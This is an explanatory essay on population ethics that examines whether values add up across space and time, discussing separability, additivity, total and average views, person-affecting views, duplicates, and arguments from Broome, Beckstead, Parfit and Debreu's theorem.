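# Do learned or reflective values add up across space and time?

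## What does it mean for values to add up across space and time?

Values add up across space and time when the worth of a world is the sum of the worth of its parts, and the worth of each part doesn't depend on what the other parts contain. The best-known example is total utilitarianism, the view that the value of a world is the sum of everyone's welfare, meaning how well each life goes for the one who lives it. Many ordinary values don't add up this way. Equality and variety, for example, are relations between people or things, so nobody can check for them by looking at one place at a time.

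Suppose a civilisation of a billion people, all with good lives, could settle a second planet too far away for any contact between the two. The second planet would hold another billion people who live just as well. Someone whose values add up would think the larger world is exactly twice as good as the smaller one. Someone who judges a world by its average welfare would see no improvement, because the average doesn't change. Someone who values variety may see some gain, though less if the new planet duplicates the old. All three agree about what life on the second planet would be like, so their disagreement is about whether its value depends on the existence of the first.

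People revise their values in response to arguments, and AI systems acquire something like values in training. Wealth and competition then affect whose values shape the future. It is hard to tell whether any of these processes favours values that add up, and answering the question requires exact terms. Most of these terms come from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares worlds with different numbers of people.

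### Separability and additivity

Two definitions do most of the work, and Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, state both precisely. They describe a population by how many people it has at each level of lifetime welfare. Write X + Z for the population that combines X with Z. A ranking of populations is *separable* when, for any X, Y and Z:

X + Z is better than Y + Z exactly when X is better than Y.

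Z stands for everyone whose existence and welfare the choice doesn't affect, such as the dead, distant aliens, or strangers on another continent. Philosophers call these people the background population. If a ranking is separable, a chooser can ignore the background population when comparing options.

*Additivity* is a stronger condition than separability. It requires a function f that turns each person's welfare w into a number, such that the better population is always the one with the larger sum of f(w). Every additive ranking is separable, because adding the same population Z to both sides of a comparison changes both sums by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

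When welfare is averaged, people unaffected by a choice do not cancel out, and their presence can change which option ranks higher. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) gives an example in which ten people already exist, each with welfare 10. Adding one person with a bad life, at −1, gives an average of 9 (99/11). Adding two people with mildly good lives, at 1 each, gives an average of 8.5 (102/12), so the average favours adding the bad life. Without the ten existing people, the ranking flips, because an average of 1 is higher than an average of −1.

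A ranking can also be separable without being additive, although such cases are rarer. Tarsney and Thomas mention one called critical-level leximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off person and moves up to the next worst-off only to break a tie. If one population is smaller, it is padded out with imaginary people at a fixed level of welfare. Shared bystanders don't affect the comparison, so the ranking is separable. But no number of large gains to the well-off can make up for a slight loss to the worst-off person, whereas in an ordinary sum, enough gains of a fixed size outweigh any finite loss. Additivity also implies that any two populations are comparable, while a separable ranking may leave some pairs unranked. According to Tarsney and colleagues, a separable ranking must be additive if it is complete, ignores who is who, counts a benefit to someone at no one's expense as an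 improvement, and makes no sudden jumps.

### Four formulas and ten billion people

Population ethics has many theories, but four formulas are enough here. In them, w is each person's welfare, Σ is the sum over everyone, and N is the number of people.

- **Total:** Σ w.
- **Critical-level:** Σ (w − c). The constant c is the critical level, the welfare above which adding a person makes the world better.
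- **Prioritarian:** Σ f(w). Here f rises with welfare but never at an increasing rate. Where it flattens, an extra unit counts for more when it goes to someone badly off.
- **Average:** Σ w / N.

The total, critical-level and prioritarian formulas are additive. The critical-level formula is the prioritarian one with f(w) = w − c, and the total formula is the critical-level one with c = 0. The average formula is not additive, because dividing by N makes each person's contribution depend on everyone else. All four formulas depend only on how many people have each level of welfare, not on who those people are, so they exclude person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be better only by being better for particular people.

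Tarsney and Thomas use an example that shows how much these formulas can differ. In it, ten billion people exist, each with welfare 1. One option raises everyone's welfare to 2. Another leaves their welfare unchanged and adds n new people with welfare 1.5.

On the total view, raising everyone yields 20 billion units of welfare, while adding n people yields 10 billion plus 1.5n. Adding people is therefore better once n exceeds about 6.7 billion. On the average view, raising everyone is better however large n is, because it yields an average of 2, while adding people raises the average from 1 towards 1.5 but never beyond.

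The same arithmetic works for the other formulas once c and f have definite values. The values below are only illustrations.

| View | Adding people at 1.5 beats raising everyone to 2 when |
|---|---|
| Total | n is above about 6.7 billion |
| Critical-level, c = 1 | n is above 20 billion |
| Critical-level, c = 1.5 or higher | never |
| Prioritarian, f(w) = √w | n is above about 3.4 billion |
| Average | never |

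"Never" appears twice in the table, for different reasons. With a critical level of 2, each new person at 1.5 makes the world worse by half a unit, so adding a trillion of them would be a catastrophe. On the average view, adding the same trillion people is a modest improvement, worth at most half as much as raising everyone's welfare. Additive values therefore don't have to favour large populations, but they nearly always make the stakes grow in proportion to the number of lives affected, for better or worse. The exception is lives exactly at the critical level, which add nothing however many there are.

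### People, moments and regions

The formulas so far add over people. One could also add over moments or regions. A region is a part of space over a stretch of time whose contents one can describe without mentioning the rest of the world. Such a description can include a mountain's height, but not the fact that it is the tallest in the galaxy. Adding over people, moments or regions can give different results, as the philosopher John Broome shows with an example in *The value of living longer*.

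Broome's seminar talk *Population, separability, and discounting* gives a simple version of the case. It compares two worlds in which exactly two people are alive at every time, always with the same welfare. In one world, each person lives for two years before someone new takes their place. In the other, each person lives for four. The two worlds look identical at any given moment, so anyone who values each moment separately and then combines the results must call them equally good. But most people think the world with longer lives is better.

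Adding over people can capture that. Over twelve years both worlds contain 24 person-years of life, divided among twelve lives in the short-lived world and six in the long-lived world. Suppose each year of life is worth w and each life must exceed a critical level c to add value. The short-lived world then scores 24w − 12c and the long-lived world scores 24w − 6c, which is 6c higher. If c is zero, the scores are equal. Broome calls the view that simply adds all welfare, across people and times, complete utilitarianism. On this view, it makes no difference how years are divided into lives.

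Equality over whole lives gets lost in the same way. In another pair of worlds from the talk, there is always one person at welfare 1 and one at welfare 2. In the first world, some people spend their whole lives at 1 and others at 2, while in the second, everyone starts at 1 and ends at 2. Only the first world is unequal over whole lives, but the two have the same distribution of welfare at every moment.

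Choosing the date at which a value is recorded can sometimes preserve the sum over moments. Broome considers assigning the deduction c to the date of each person's death. He is wary of such moves in general, with reason, because a theorist who already knows the total can always spread it over dates arbitrarily. Less arbitrary attempts can fail outright. Suppose we count each person's lifespan as part of their welfare at every moment, and compare a world in which everyone lives two years with one that mixes one-year and three-year lives, each with two people alive at any time. In both worlds, the lifespans of those alive sum to four years at every moment, although the average life in the mixed world lasts only a year and a half. The sum doesn't reflect this difference because longer lives are counted at more moments.

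Whether a view is additive between regions depends on where the boundaries fall and whether anything that matters on that view crosses them. Suppose that whole lives are what matter. Regions one second long then can't be valued one by one, because none of them contains a whole life. But if a region covers an isolated planet from its first settler to its last, it contains only whole lives, so adding over people and adding over regions give the same result.

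This leaves room for views that add between units but are holistic within each, meaning that a unit's value depends on relations among its contents. The philosopher Kalle Grill has defended one such view, the Sum of Averages View, which takes the average lifetime welfare of everyone born in a given period, such as a year, and adds these averages over all periods. Tarsney and colleagues point out that the average and total views are the two extremes of this family, since the formula gives the plain average when everyone is in a single group and the total when each person is in a separate group.

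Views between the extremes can rank one outcome above another even though it is worse for everyone. Tarsney and colleagues show this with an example of three people. In outcome A, people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in the first period and a person with welfare 11 is born in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, which sum to 37. In outcome B, each person is one unit worse off, and the person who had 21 is born in the second period instead of the first. The averages are now 30 and 15, so the sum rises to 45. They take this as decisive against every view strictly between the extremes, and it is hard to see a good reply when people can move between the groups. The example has less force against a view whose units are whole isolated worlds, since hardly any choice would move a person from one unit to another. Such a view would look thoroughly holistic to someone governing one planet but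 additive to someone choosing how many planets to settle.

Additive values need not be about welfare. An agent that wants only paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI, values a world by the number of paperclips in it, which is a sum over regions. An agent could also value worlds additively by how many unspoiled valleys they contain, or by how little suffering. Conversely, some utilitarian views, such as average utilitarianism, are not additive. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, describes a consequence that additive views share. If value is separable across space and time "at some level of granularity", some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be the size of a planet with a long history, or of a sugar cube.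 A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser would disagree about what it consists of.

### Gambles, linear views and bounded views

The comparisons so far have been between certain outcomes, but the outcomes of our choices are rarely certain, and a ranking of certain outcomes does not settle how to rank gambles over them. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, distinguishes additivity from expected value theory. Additivity is the claim that one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when it contains at least as much total value. Expected value theory adds the claim that the best gamble is the one with the highest probability-weighted average of that total. One can accept additivity without accepting this second claim, which is risk neutrality.

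Suppose two people both rank outcomes by the number of flourishing galaxies, with more being better. They can have one flourishing galaxy for certain, or a fifty-fifty chance of three or none. One person is risk-neutral and takes the gamble, because its expected number of galaxies is 1.5. The other scores an outcome with G galaxies at G/(G + 1) and maximises the expected score. This person declines the gamble, because its expected score is 0.375 and the sure galaxy scores 0.5. The two would always agree when choosing between certain outcomes, because G/(G + 1) increases with G.

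Separability can fail for gambles even when it holds for sure outcomes. If we add a hundred flourishing galaxies that exist either way, the cautious person switches to the gamble, which now scores about 0.99024 against about 0.99020 for the sure option. Calling a view additive therefore tells us how it ranks certain outcomes, but its attitude to risk has to be stated separately.

The score G/(G + 1) never reaches 1, so it is a *bounded* view, one on which value cannot exceed a fixed limit, however large the world. *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a more elaborate bounded view, in which very similar experiences add less and less value and the limit comes from the finite range of experiences worth having. A view is *linear in resources* when the best achievable value grows in proportion to the resources available. Forethought estimates that humanity could ever affect 20 billion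 galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that fills the Milky Way but does little of value with the rest achieves one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Under the score G/(G + 1), the same society achieves half the limit.

Additive value is also linear in resources if regions are alike. Each region contributes independently, so the best plan for one is the best plan for all, and N regions give N times as much value. Forethought treats additivity and linearity as equivalent at large scales, which goes a little too far. Linearity concerns only the best achievable value, while additivity constrains every comparison. For example, if value is total welfare multiplied by a score for equality that runs from 0 to 1, the best achievable value still doubles when resources double, since everyone can be made equally well off. But additivity fails, because the value of any one region depends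 on how the others are doing.

Forethought also uses gambles to measure value. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of the other. This measure builds in risk neutrality about value. If each of the roughly 10²² stars within reach could support about as much value as the sun, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be worth some 10¹⁷ times as much as the certainty of a wonderful society confined to the solar system. Forethought adds that a linear view is compatible with a rule against taking such gambles, because judging a prospect to be more valuable doesn't imply that one is permitted to choose it.

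Risk neutrality raises a more technical problem when total value has no limit. Wilkinson illustrates it with the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Adding these terms in a different order can produce any total, so the game has no expected value. Wilkinson argues that the evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over the value of the distant future that also has no expected value. If so, someone who adds up value impartially and relies on expected value alone can never judge one real option better than another. One could keep the sum and give up risk neutrality, but Wilkinson prefers to keep both and offers a stronger rule for comparing gambles that have no expected value.

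## Which views refuse to value regions one at a time?

Holistic views, such as those that value variety or equality, make the value of what happens in one place depend on what happens elsewhere. Person-affecting views can make the value of a happy life depend on whether that person would have existed anyway. Some of these views only rule out adding up value across the moments of a life or the contents of a room, and still let us value distant planets independently.

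### Wholes worth more than their parts

The classic statement of holism is in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore argued that the value of a whole may bear "no regular proportion" to the summed values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic. His example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Awareness alone can't be worth much either, because people are often aware of dull things, and those experiences may be worth nothing. Yet Moore thought awareness of something beautiful is very valuable, so the value must belong to the combination.

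Moore insisted that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. On his view, looking at a painting creates a new and more valuable whole that includes the painting, but doesn't make the painting itself more valuable. This only changes what the extra value is assigned to, and value still isn't additive. Suppose the painting is worth 0, bare awareness is worth 1, and the two together are worth 100. Making the painting then improves the world by 99 if a viewer is there, and by nothing if the place is empty.

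A viewer and a painting are usually in the same room, so any region that contains the room contains the whole combination. Someone could therefore accept everything Moore wrote about beauty and still add up the values of different planets. Those values fail to be independent only if some valuable whole has parts on more than one planet, and Moore's principle doesn't settle whether any does. Some philosophers also doubt the principle itself, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* questions it too. Perhaps only the experience of beauty has value, in which case there aren't two values to add.

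### Variety and duplicates

Variety is a better candidate for a relation that matters across great distances. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gives the best-known argument for it. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one highly optimised experience and replay it everywhere it could reach until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks this future would be close to worthless, even though nobody in it would suffer or feel bored. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he says that losing any one of boredom, sympathy or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value.

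Suppose the first instance of a civilisation is worth v and each exact copy is worth dv, where d is between 0 and 1. Then N identical civilisations are worth v(1 + (N − 1)d), while N different ones, each as good as the first, are worth Nv. If d is 0.1, a thousand identical civilisations are worth about 101v, compared with 1,000v for a thousand different ones.

Separability also fails, because the best choice here can depend on what exists in regions we can never reach. Suppose we can build either civilisation X, worth v, or a slightly worse civilisation Y, worth 0.9v. If neither exists yet, we should build X. But if X already exists in an unreachable galaxy, another X adds only 0.1v, so Y is the better choice.

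Yudkowsky's example is more convincing about a single mind than about galaxies. A mind stuck in one moment forever misses something, but it is less clear that a rich and varied civilisation loses anything because another one just like it exists far away. Yudkowsky also thinks that the human taste for novelty is an accident of evolution. He argues that most minds that maximise some goal would explore only until they found a good option and then repeat it. If he is right, we can't expect agents to value variety for its own sake unless they somehow inherit the taste for it.

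A copy could also add less value because it may not produce a second experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, distinguishes Duplication, the thesis that two brains in identical conscious states have two experiences, from Unification, the thesis that they share one. If Unification is true, regions are not independent, because whether a brain adds any experience to the world depends on other brains, however distant.

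Bostrom rejects Unification, partly because of what it implies about pain. If it were true, copying a brain in severe agony would add no pain to the world, so there would be no hedonistic reason not to do it. If the universe is also infinite, which Bostrom considers quite likely, every possible human brain state would almost certainly occur somewhere whatever we did, so nobody could cause any pain or pleasure. He adds that, on this view, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state found nowhere else, and stop at 10:34.

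In *One Self*, Arnold Zuboff (1990) defends Unification by imagining that you and a duplicate lie side by side and exchange your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any step, yet by the end you seem to have. Zuboff concludes that you were in both places all along. Bostrom seems right to reply that there can be two streams of experience in this case, whatever we decide about who is who.

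Even if there are two experiences, we can ask whether the second is worth as much as the first. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai supposes that we all live in a simulation that runs in 100 identical copies. The owners are short of money and can either keep one copy for certain or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing everything. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, so a risk-neutral person who gives each copy full value is indifferent. Dai prefers to keep one for certain and guesses most people would agree, because extra copies seem to add little as long as one survives.

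One commenter on Dai's essay suggested a test in which somebody else is certain to keep another 50 copies running. Indifference between the sure option and the gamble then looks more reasonable, which matches the formula above. With d = 0.1, the sure option is worth v and the gamble 0.109v if there are no other copies, but each adds an expected 0.1v if 50 others are safe. So the right choice depends on servers that neither option affects. The test doesn't prove that copies are worth less, since ordinary risk aversion about the number of copies would shift preferences in the same direction.

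The case for discounting copies also looks weaker when the copies are suffering. Another commenter accepted that 50 synchronised copies under torture are no worse than one. Bostrom finds it implausible that a copy elsewhere could make torture less wrong, and most people would probably agree. Someone who agrees with both Dai and Bostrom needs to explain why repetition reduces the value of good experiences but not the badness of bad ones.

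### The shape of a life

Heathwood (2013) observes in *Organic Unities* that, on the simplest view, the value of a life is the sum of the values of its days. Broome's examples have already shown that adding up moments can ignore how long each person lives. The philosopher David Velleman argues that it also ignores the order of events in a life.

Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins in bliss and ends in misery. We can match them moment for moment so that they contain the same total well-being. Velleman expects most people to judge the improving life better. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, calls this the shape of a life hypothesis. Velleman doubts that we prefer the improving life because we secretly imagine the joys of maturity as greater than those of childhood.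 People asked to explain their preference, he thinks, would say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse.

He thinks what matters is how events are connected, not when they happen. A politician who could have ten years of success in his thirties or his fifties, and knew nothing else about the two careers, might well be indifferent. But ten bad years of marriage might end in divorce and a happy second marriage, or they might become the foundation of later happiness in the same marriage. The person may be equally well off on every day of both lives, but in the second the bad years weren't wasted.

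*A new well-being atomism* (2022), however, defends the view that a life's value depends solely on the value of each of its moments. One could defend such a view by saying that a couple's happy moments are better when they grow out of earlier trouble. The life's value would then still be the sum of its moments' values, but the value of later moments would depend on earlier ones. The view therefore wouldn't be additive over moments in the sense used here, which requires each moment's contribution to be independent.

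Neither the length of a life nor its shape (whether it gets better or worse over time) prevents us from adding up value across isolated planets. Perhaps the shape of a civilisation's history matters too, and a rise is better than a decline. A region would then have to be large enough to contain a civilisation's whole history, but two civilisations that never make contact share no history, so they could still be valued separately.

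### Equality between people who never meet

If we value equality between places, the value of helping one place can depend on how well off another is, even if the two have no contact. Imagine two colonies of the same size on different planets, with no inequality inside either. Suppose we value the pair at its total welfare minus g times the gap between the two colonies' totals. One more unit of welfare for the richer colony is then worth 1 − g, because it widens the gap, while one more unit for the poorer colony is worth 1 + g. If g is one half, the same improvement to one colony is worth three times as much when the other colony is richer as when it is poorer.

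If g is above 1, making the richer colony worse off would be an improvement, even though it would benefit nobody. Many philosophers regard that as a serious objection to valuing equality this way. The prioritarian formula avoids the problem because the weight it gives to a benefit depends only on the recipient's own welfare.

One could also deny that equality matters between people who never interact. Frick (2014) gives this idea some support in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, arguing that demands of justice arise from social interaction with other people, who can ask us to justify our shared institutions to them. If equality matters only as part of justice in this sense, two colonies out of contact can't be unjustly unequal, and we can judge each by itself. So the egalitarians whose views conflict with additivity across space are those who think a gap is bad even when nobody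 on either side could know about it.

### People who would exist anyway

Person-affecting views raise a different problem, because the value of a region can depend on what would have existed in its place. *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (Narveson 1967) argued that utilitarians should consider only how an act would affect people, and that people who never exist aren't a special kind of people. Narveson later said its main point was that utilitarianism doesn't commit one to making happy people, "but only to making people happy". Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* contrasts this with an impersonal principle that we ought simply to increase happiness.

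Most people are not neutral about new lives full of suffering. Frick defends the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be worth living.

Person-affecting views differ in whom they count. On some versions, only people alive now count, and on others, only people who will exist whichever option we choose. On moderate versions, "extra" people count, but less than others. Beckstead (2013) argues in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that both asymmetric and moderate versions face extreme difficulties.

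Once we know who counts, such a view can be additive. Suppose we count only people who exist whichever option we choose, and add up their welfare. Ann lives on Earth, and Bea may be born on a distant planet.

| Option | Ann's welfare | Bea's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 9 | 8 |
| Keep | 10 | 2 |
| No Bea | 9.5 | never exists |

If only Share and Keep are available, Bea exists either way, so both people count, and Share scores 17 to Keep's 12. If No Bea is also available, Bea's existence depends on the choice, so only Ann counts, and Keep scores 10 to Share's 9. Adding a third option has reversed the ranking of the other two. Yet under Share, Bea's planet contains the same things in both cases, so we can't tell from the planet's contents alone whether to count her.

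The version that counts only present people has a similar problem with time. Bea starts to count when she is born, so the ranking can change over time even when nothing unexpected happens.

Many philosophers think that the ranking of two outcomes shouldn't depend on whether a third is available, a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Frick challenges a version of it. Rejecting it may be reasonable in order to keep a person-affecting view, but doing so rules out giving each region a fixed value and adding those values up.

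### Can adding a happy person be neutral?

In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) finds Narveson's slogan attractive but argues that it can't be correct about goodness. He thinks the intuition behind it is deeply held. For example, when economists estimate the value of road safety, they count the people saved but routinely ignore the descendants those people will have.

"Neutral" can't mean "equally good", because then at most one level of welfare could be neutral, and the intuition covers a wide range of levels. Suppose adding a person with welfare 4 is exactly as good as not adding her, and so is adding her with welfare 7. Then the two additions are equally good. But adding her with welfare 7 is better, since it is better for her and makes no difference to anyone else.

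We could instead say that adding her is neither better nor worse than not adding her, nor equally good. Broome's objection to this idea involves three worlds, with numbers that are only illustrative.

- In A, a man has welfare 8 and a certain woman never exists.
- In B, he has 8 and she exists with 3.
- In C, both have 6.

If her welfare is within the neutral range, B is not worse than A. C is better than B because it has more total welfare and shares it equally, so C is not worse than A. But moving from A to C harms the man and adds a woman whose existence is supposed to be neutral, and a bad change plus a neutral change should be bad overall. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it cancels out the harm.

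Broome expects climate change to kill tens of millions of people and also to change how many people are ever born. If that change in population is greedily neutral, it will probably cancel the badness of the deaths, so climate change will not be bad. He finds this absurd and concludes that there is at most one neutral level.

A single neutral level looks like the critical level in the additive formula, but Broome allows that the neutral level may depend on how many people already exist and how well off they are. If it does, additivity still fails. So his argument rules out one rival to additivity but doesn't establish additivity.

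Broome also suggests that the intuition may survive as a claim about our responsibilities. A couple who could improve the world by having a child may do nothing wrong by not having one. Frick develops a view along these lines, using an analogy with promises. We have a reason not to make promises we can't keep, but no reason to make a promise merely because we could keep it. Similarly, he thinks we have a moral reason to make sure that if we create a person, their life is at least worth living. We can comply by creating someone with a good life or by creating nobody. If any life we could create would be miserable, we can comply only by creating nobody.

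This gives exactly the asymmetry Frick wanted. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider his account more plausible than earlier ones, but they argue that it relies on a further asymmetry he leaves unexplained. Frick admits that his notion of a moral standard is itself lopsided, since failing one gives us a reason to avoid an outcome while meeting one gives us no reason to seek it. He therefore offers a separate argument that happiness matters only because people matter, so if someone never exists, there is nobody whose missing happiness could matter.

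*Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that Frick conflates reasons directed at a particular individual with reasons that apply only if that individual exists. The objection has force, because someone might have a child partly for the sake of the good life the child would have, and this reason would concern the child even before the child existed. The analogy with promises shows how our reasons to benefit people could depend on their existence, but it doesn't show that they do.

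### Two identical colonies or two different ones

Suppose a government will grow settlers from embryos and found two colonies too far apart for any contact. The first will be Alder. The second will be either an exact duplicate of Alder or Birch, a colony with its own languages, art and history. Each colony will have a million people, all with welfare 10, and neither choice will affect anyone alive today. The table shows which plan is better on each view, both in this case and if everyone in Birch has welfare 9 instead. Scores are in millions of units, and g is one half in the equality view.

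| View | Birch at 10 | Birch at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | equal, 20 each | duplicate, 20 to 19 |
| Variety, with copies worth a tenth | Birch, 20 to 11 | Birch, 19 to 11 |
| Total utilitarianism with Unification | Birch, 20 to 10 | Birch, 19 to 10 |
| Equality across colonies | equal, 20 each | duplicate, 20 to 18.5 |
| Only present people count | no difference | no difference |
| Only people who exist either way count | no difference | no difference |

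Velleman's view gives the same verdicts as total utilitarianism if the welfare figures already reflect the shape of each life, because each life takes place within a single colony. We can't apply Moore's principle until we decide whether two colonies that will never know of each other can form a valuable whole.

The bottom two rows show a problem with the simplest person-affecting views. On these views, it would not matter if everyone in Birch were worse off than everyone in the duplicate, because the settlers would be different people and nobody would be worse off than they would otherwise have been. Parfit named this the non-identity problem. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer proposes a person-affecting view meant to solve it while keeping the asymmetry. On his view, the happiness in a new life can justify creating it but never requires us to, yet we can still be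 required to make future people's lives better rather than worse.

The problem disappears if the same people would live at the second site under either plan. Suppose a million people who are already alive will move there, and each will have welfare 10 under one plan and 9 under the other. Both simple person-affecting views then count all of them and add up their welfare, so the first plan is better by a million units, as it is under total utilitarianism.

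## Why might reflection lead to additive values?

People who reflect on their values sometimes find that those values have implications they can't accept. The best-known argument for additive values starts from one such implication of averaging, that whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Other arguments start from more abstract assumptions about independence or risk and use a theorem to show that total value is a sum.

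### The Egyptology objection

Suppose 100 people lived in ancient Egypt and 900 people live at all other times and places, and the 900 have an average welfare of 5. A couple today could have a child with welfare 5, without affecting anyone else. If the Egyptians each had welfare 2, the average over everyone is 4.7 and the child would raise it slightly, but if they each had welfare 8, the average is 5.3 and the child would lower it. On the average view, the couple can't tell whether having the child would make the world better until they know how well the Egyptians lived.

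Adding a person with welfare w to N people whose average is a changes the average by (w − a)/(N + 1). One child changes the average less in a larger population, but whether the change is good or bad still depends on whether w is above a.

Tarsney and colleagues credit this objection to Jeff McMahan, who raised it in 1981, and the Egyptian illustration to Parfit. The principle behind the objection is separability. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, finds it obvious that Egyptology is irrelevant to present-day decisions, and thinks the same about events in distant galaxies unrelated to our choices.

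One could try to save averaging by averaging only over contemporaries, as Grill does in *Sum of Averages*. The Egyptians would then no longer affect our decisions, but they would still affect those of their contemporaries. Tarsney and colleagues imagine a woman in ancient Mesoamerica deciding whether to have a child. She could never have met an Egyptian or learned that Egypt existed, and the welfare of Egyptians seems as irrelevant to her choice as to ours. If animals count too, a couple might have a reason to avoid having a child in years when periodical cicadas hatch, because a happy child raises the average more in a smaller birth cohort.

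Physics causes a further problem for averaging over contemporaries. Observers who move at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first. So whether two people in different galaxies belong to the same birth cohort can depend on who is measuring, and it's hard to believe that the value of a life depends on that.

### Judging each period by itself

Beckstead applies a similar idea to the whole of history. He imagines a computer program that estimates how good a possible history of the world would be by dividing it into long periods, of perhaps 100 or 10,000 years, scoring each period by what happens in it, and combining the scores. His main assumption about how the scores combine is Period Independence. By and large, when a period goes better, history as a whole goes better, by an amount that doesn't depend on what happens in other periods. This assumption is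 about value, and allows that what happens in one period affects what happens in later ones.

Beckstead argues for this with a story. World leaders commission a study of whether to build an asteroid deflection system and decide that it is well worth the cost, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by people who now live in an unreachable region of spacetime, and that there were once a great many of these people, all with wonderful lives. The leaders conclude that the system is much less important than they had thought, because the universe has already contained so much value. Beckstead finds this conclusion unreasonable, and most readers will probably agree.

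Suppose our history so far contains 100 units of welfare and our future will contain 10,000 more, except that there is a 1% chance of an asteroid ending it now. The system would remove this risk but reduce welfare by 150 units. If the leaders maximise the expected square root of total welfare, they should build the system, because that expected value is about 99.75 if they build it and about 99.59 if they don't. If the people who planted life on Earth had a million units of welfare, the values become about 1,004.96 and 1,004.99, so the leaders should cancel the project.

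Like the cautious person choosing between galaxies, these leaders take unaffected strangers into account only when their own choices involve risk. So if we find the story persuasive, it supports independence for gambles as well as for guaranteed outcomes.

Critics may reply that the overall shape of history matters, such as its high points, its direction, or the variety and equality between its periods. Beckstead's approach can count all of these within a period but not across periods. His main answer is that we should be more confident that the leaders are wrong to change their minds than that these ideals apply across periods. He also argues that several of the ideals favour a long future anyway, since the best times are probably still to come. This second argument defends his conclusion about the importance of the future, but it doesn't support Period Independence.

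Period Independence is already close to additivity, because it means that each period makes its own fixed contribution. Beckstead offers it as an approximation, not a final theory. Someone who doubts it will want additivity derived from weaker premises.

### From independent rankings to a sum

We could agree that the Egyptians shouldn't change our rankings without agreeing that each life or region adds a fixed amount of value. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved a theorem that comes close to deriving the second claim from the first. It applies to rankings of outcomes with three or more parts, all of which matter. If the ranking is complete and continuous, and every group of parts is separable from the rest, then we can give each part a number so that the better outcome always has the larger sum. Continuity means, roughly, that tiny changes never cause sudden jumps in the ranking.

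The idea of the proof is to build a measuring scale for each part. Take three planets, A, B and C.

1. Choose a starting point for each planet and a small improvement to A. Call this improvement one unit.
2. Find an improvement to B that is exactly as good as A's, and another to C. Continuity guarantees that these exist if the unit is small enough.
3. Find a further improvement to A, on top of the first, that is exactly as good as the unit improvement to B. This is A's second unit. Repeating the step gives a scale for A, and the same method gives scales for B and C.
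4. Check that the scales agree. Two units on A and one on B should be exactly as good as one on A and two on B. We can swap A's second unit for C's first, because separability guarantees that this swap is neutral whatever is happening on B. We can swap B's second unit for C's first in the same way. Both combinations then turn into one unit on each planet, so they are equally good.
5. Repeat everything with smaller and smaller units until every possible condition of each planet has a number.

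The fourth step shows why two parts aren't enough. The earlier egalitarian view values two colonies at their total welfare minus half the gap between them. Helping either colony is an improvement however the other is doing, so each colony is separable. But you can't reproduce this ranking by scoring each colony on its own and adding the scores.

The same egalitarian has to give up separability when there are three colonies. Suppose the value is the total minus half the gap between the best-off and worst-off colonies. We can give the first two colonies either 5 each, or 3 and 9. If the third colony has 5, the equal division is better, by 15 to 14. If the third has 20, the unequal division is better, by 23.5 to 22.5. Debreu's theorem gives this egalitarian no reason to change their mind, because it assumes the independence they deny. But it does show that if they accepted full independence,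 along with completeness and continuity, they would have to accept additivity too.

Rejecting continuity is a viable option. Beckstead points out that Period Independence is consistent with the view that no number of barely good periods is as good as a few excellent ones. Such a view can treat periods independently without adding their values into a single sum.

The theorem is well suited to regions because a region can be empty, which lets the list of regions stay fixed while the population changes. But it doesn't require regions to count equally, so someone who gives the future less weight can also have additive values.

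To rule that out, Beckstead needs another premise, that the value of a period doesn't depend on when it occurs. He calls this Temporal Impartiality. He borrows Parfit's example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood. A child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later, and the injury is the same either way. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier injury would count as over a hundred times worse, which is very hard to believe.

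Adding over people is harder than adding over regions, because different people exist in different outcomes. It requires separability over people, which Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert call existence independence in later work. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), they rely on a weaker axiom, independence of the utilities of the dead, and still derive critical-level formulas that add up some function of each person's welfare. They also find that the axiom rules out social discounting.

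Roughly, if a life's date makes no difference to its value, then a rule that lets us ignore the dead also lets us ignore every unaffected group. This is because we can imagine that any such group lived and died before the choice arose.

Wilkinson cites a similar theorem from Teruji Thomas's *Separability and Population Ethics* (2022). It assumes, among other things, that only welfare matters. Someone who values variety or beauty for its own sake can object to that assumption before considering separability.

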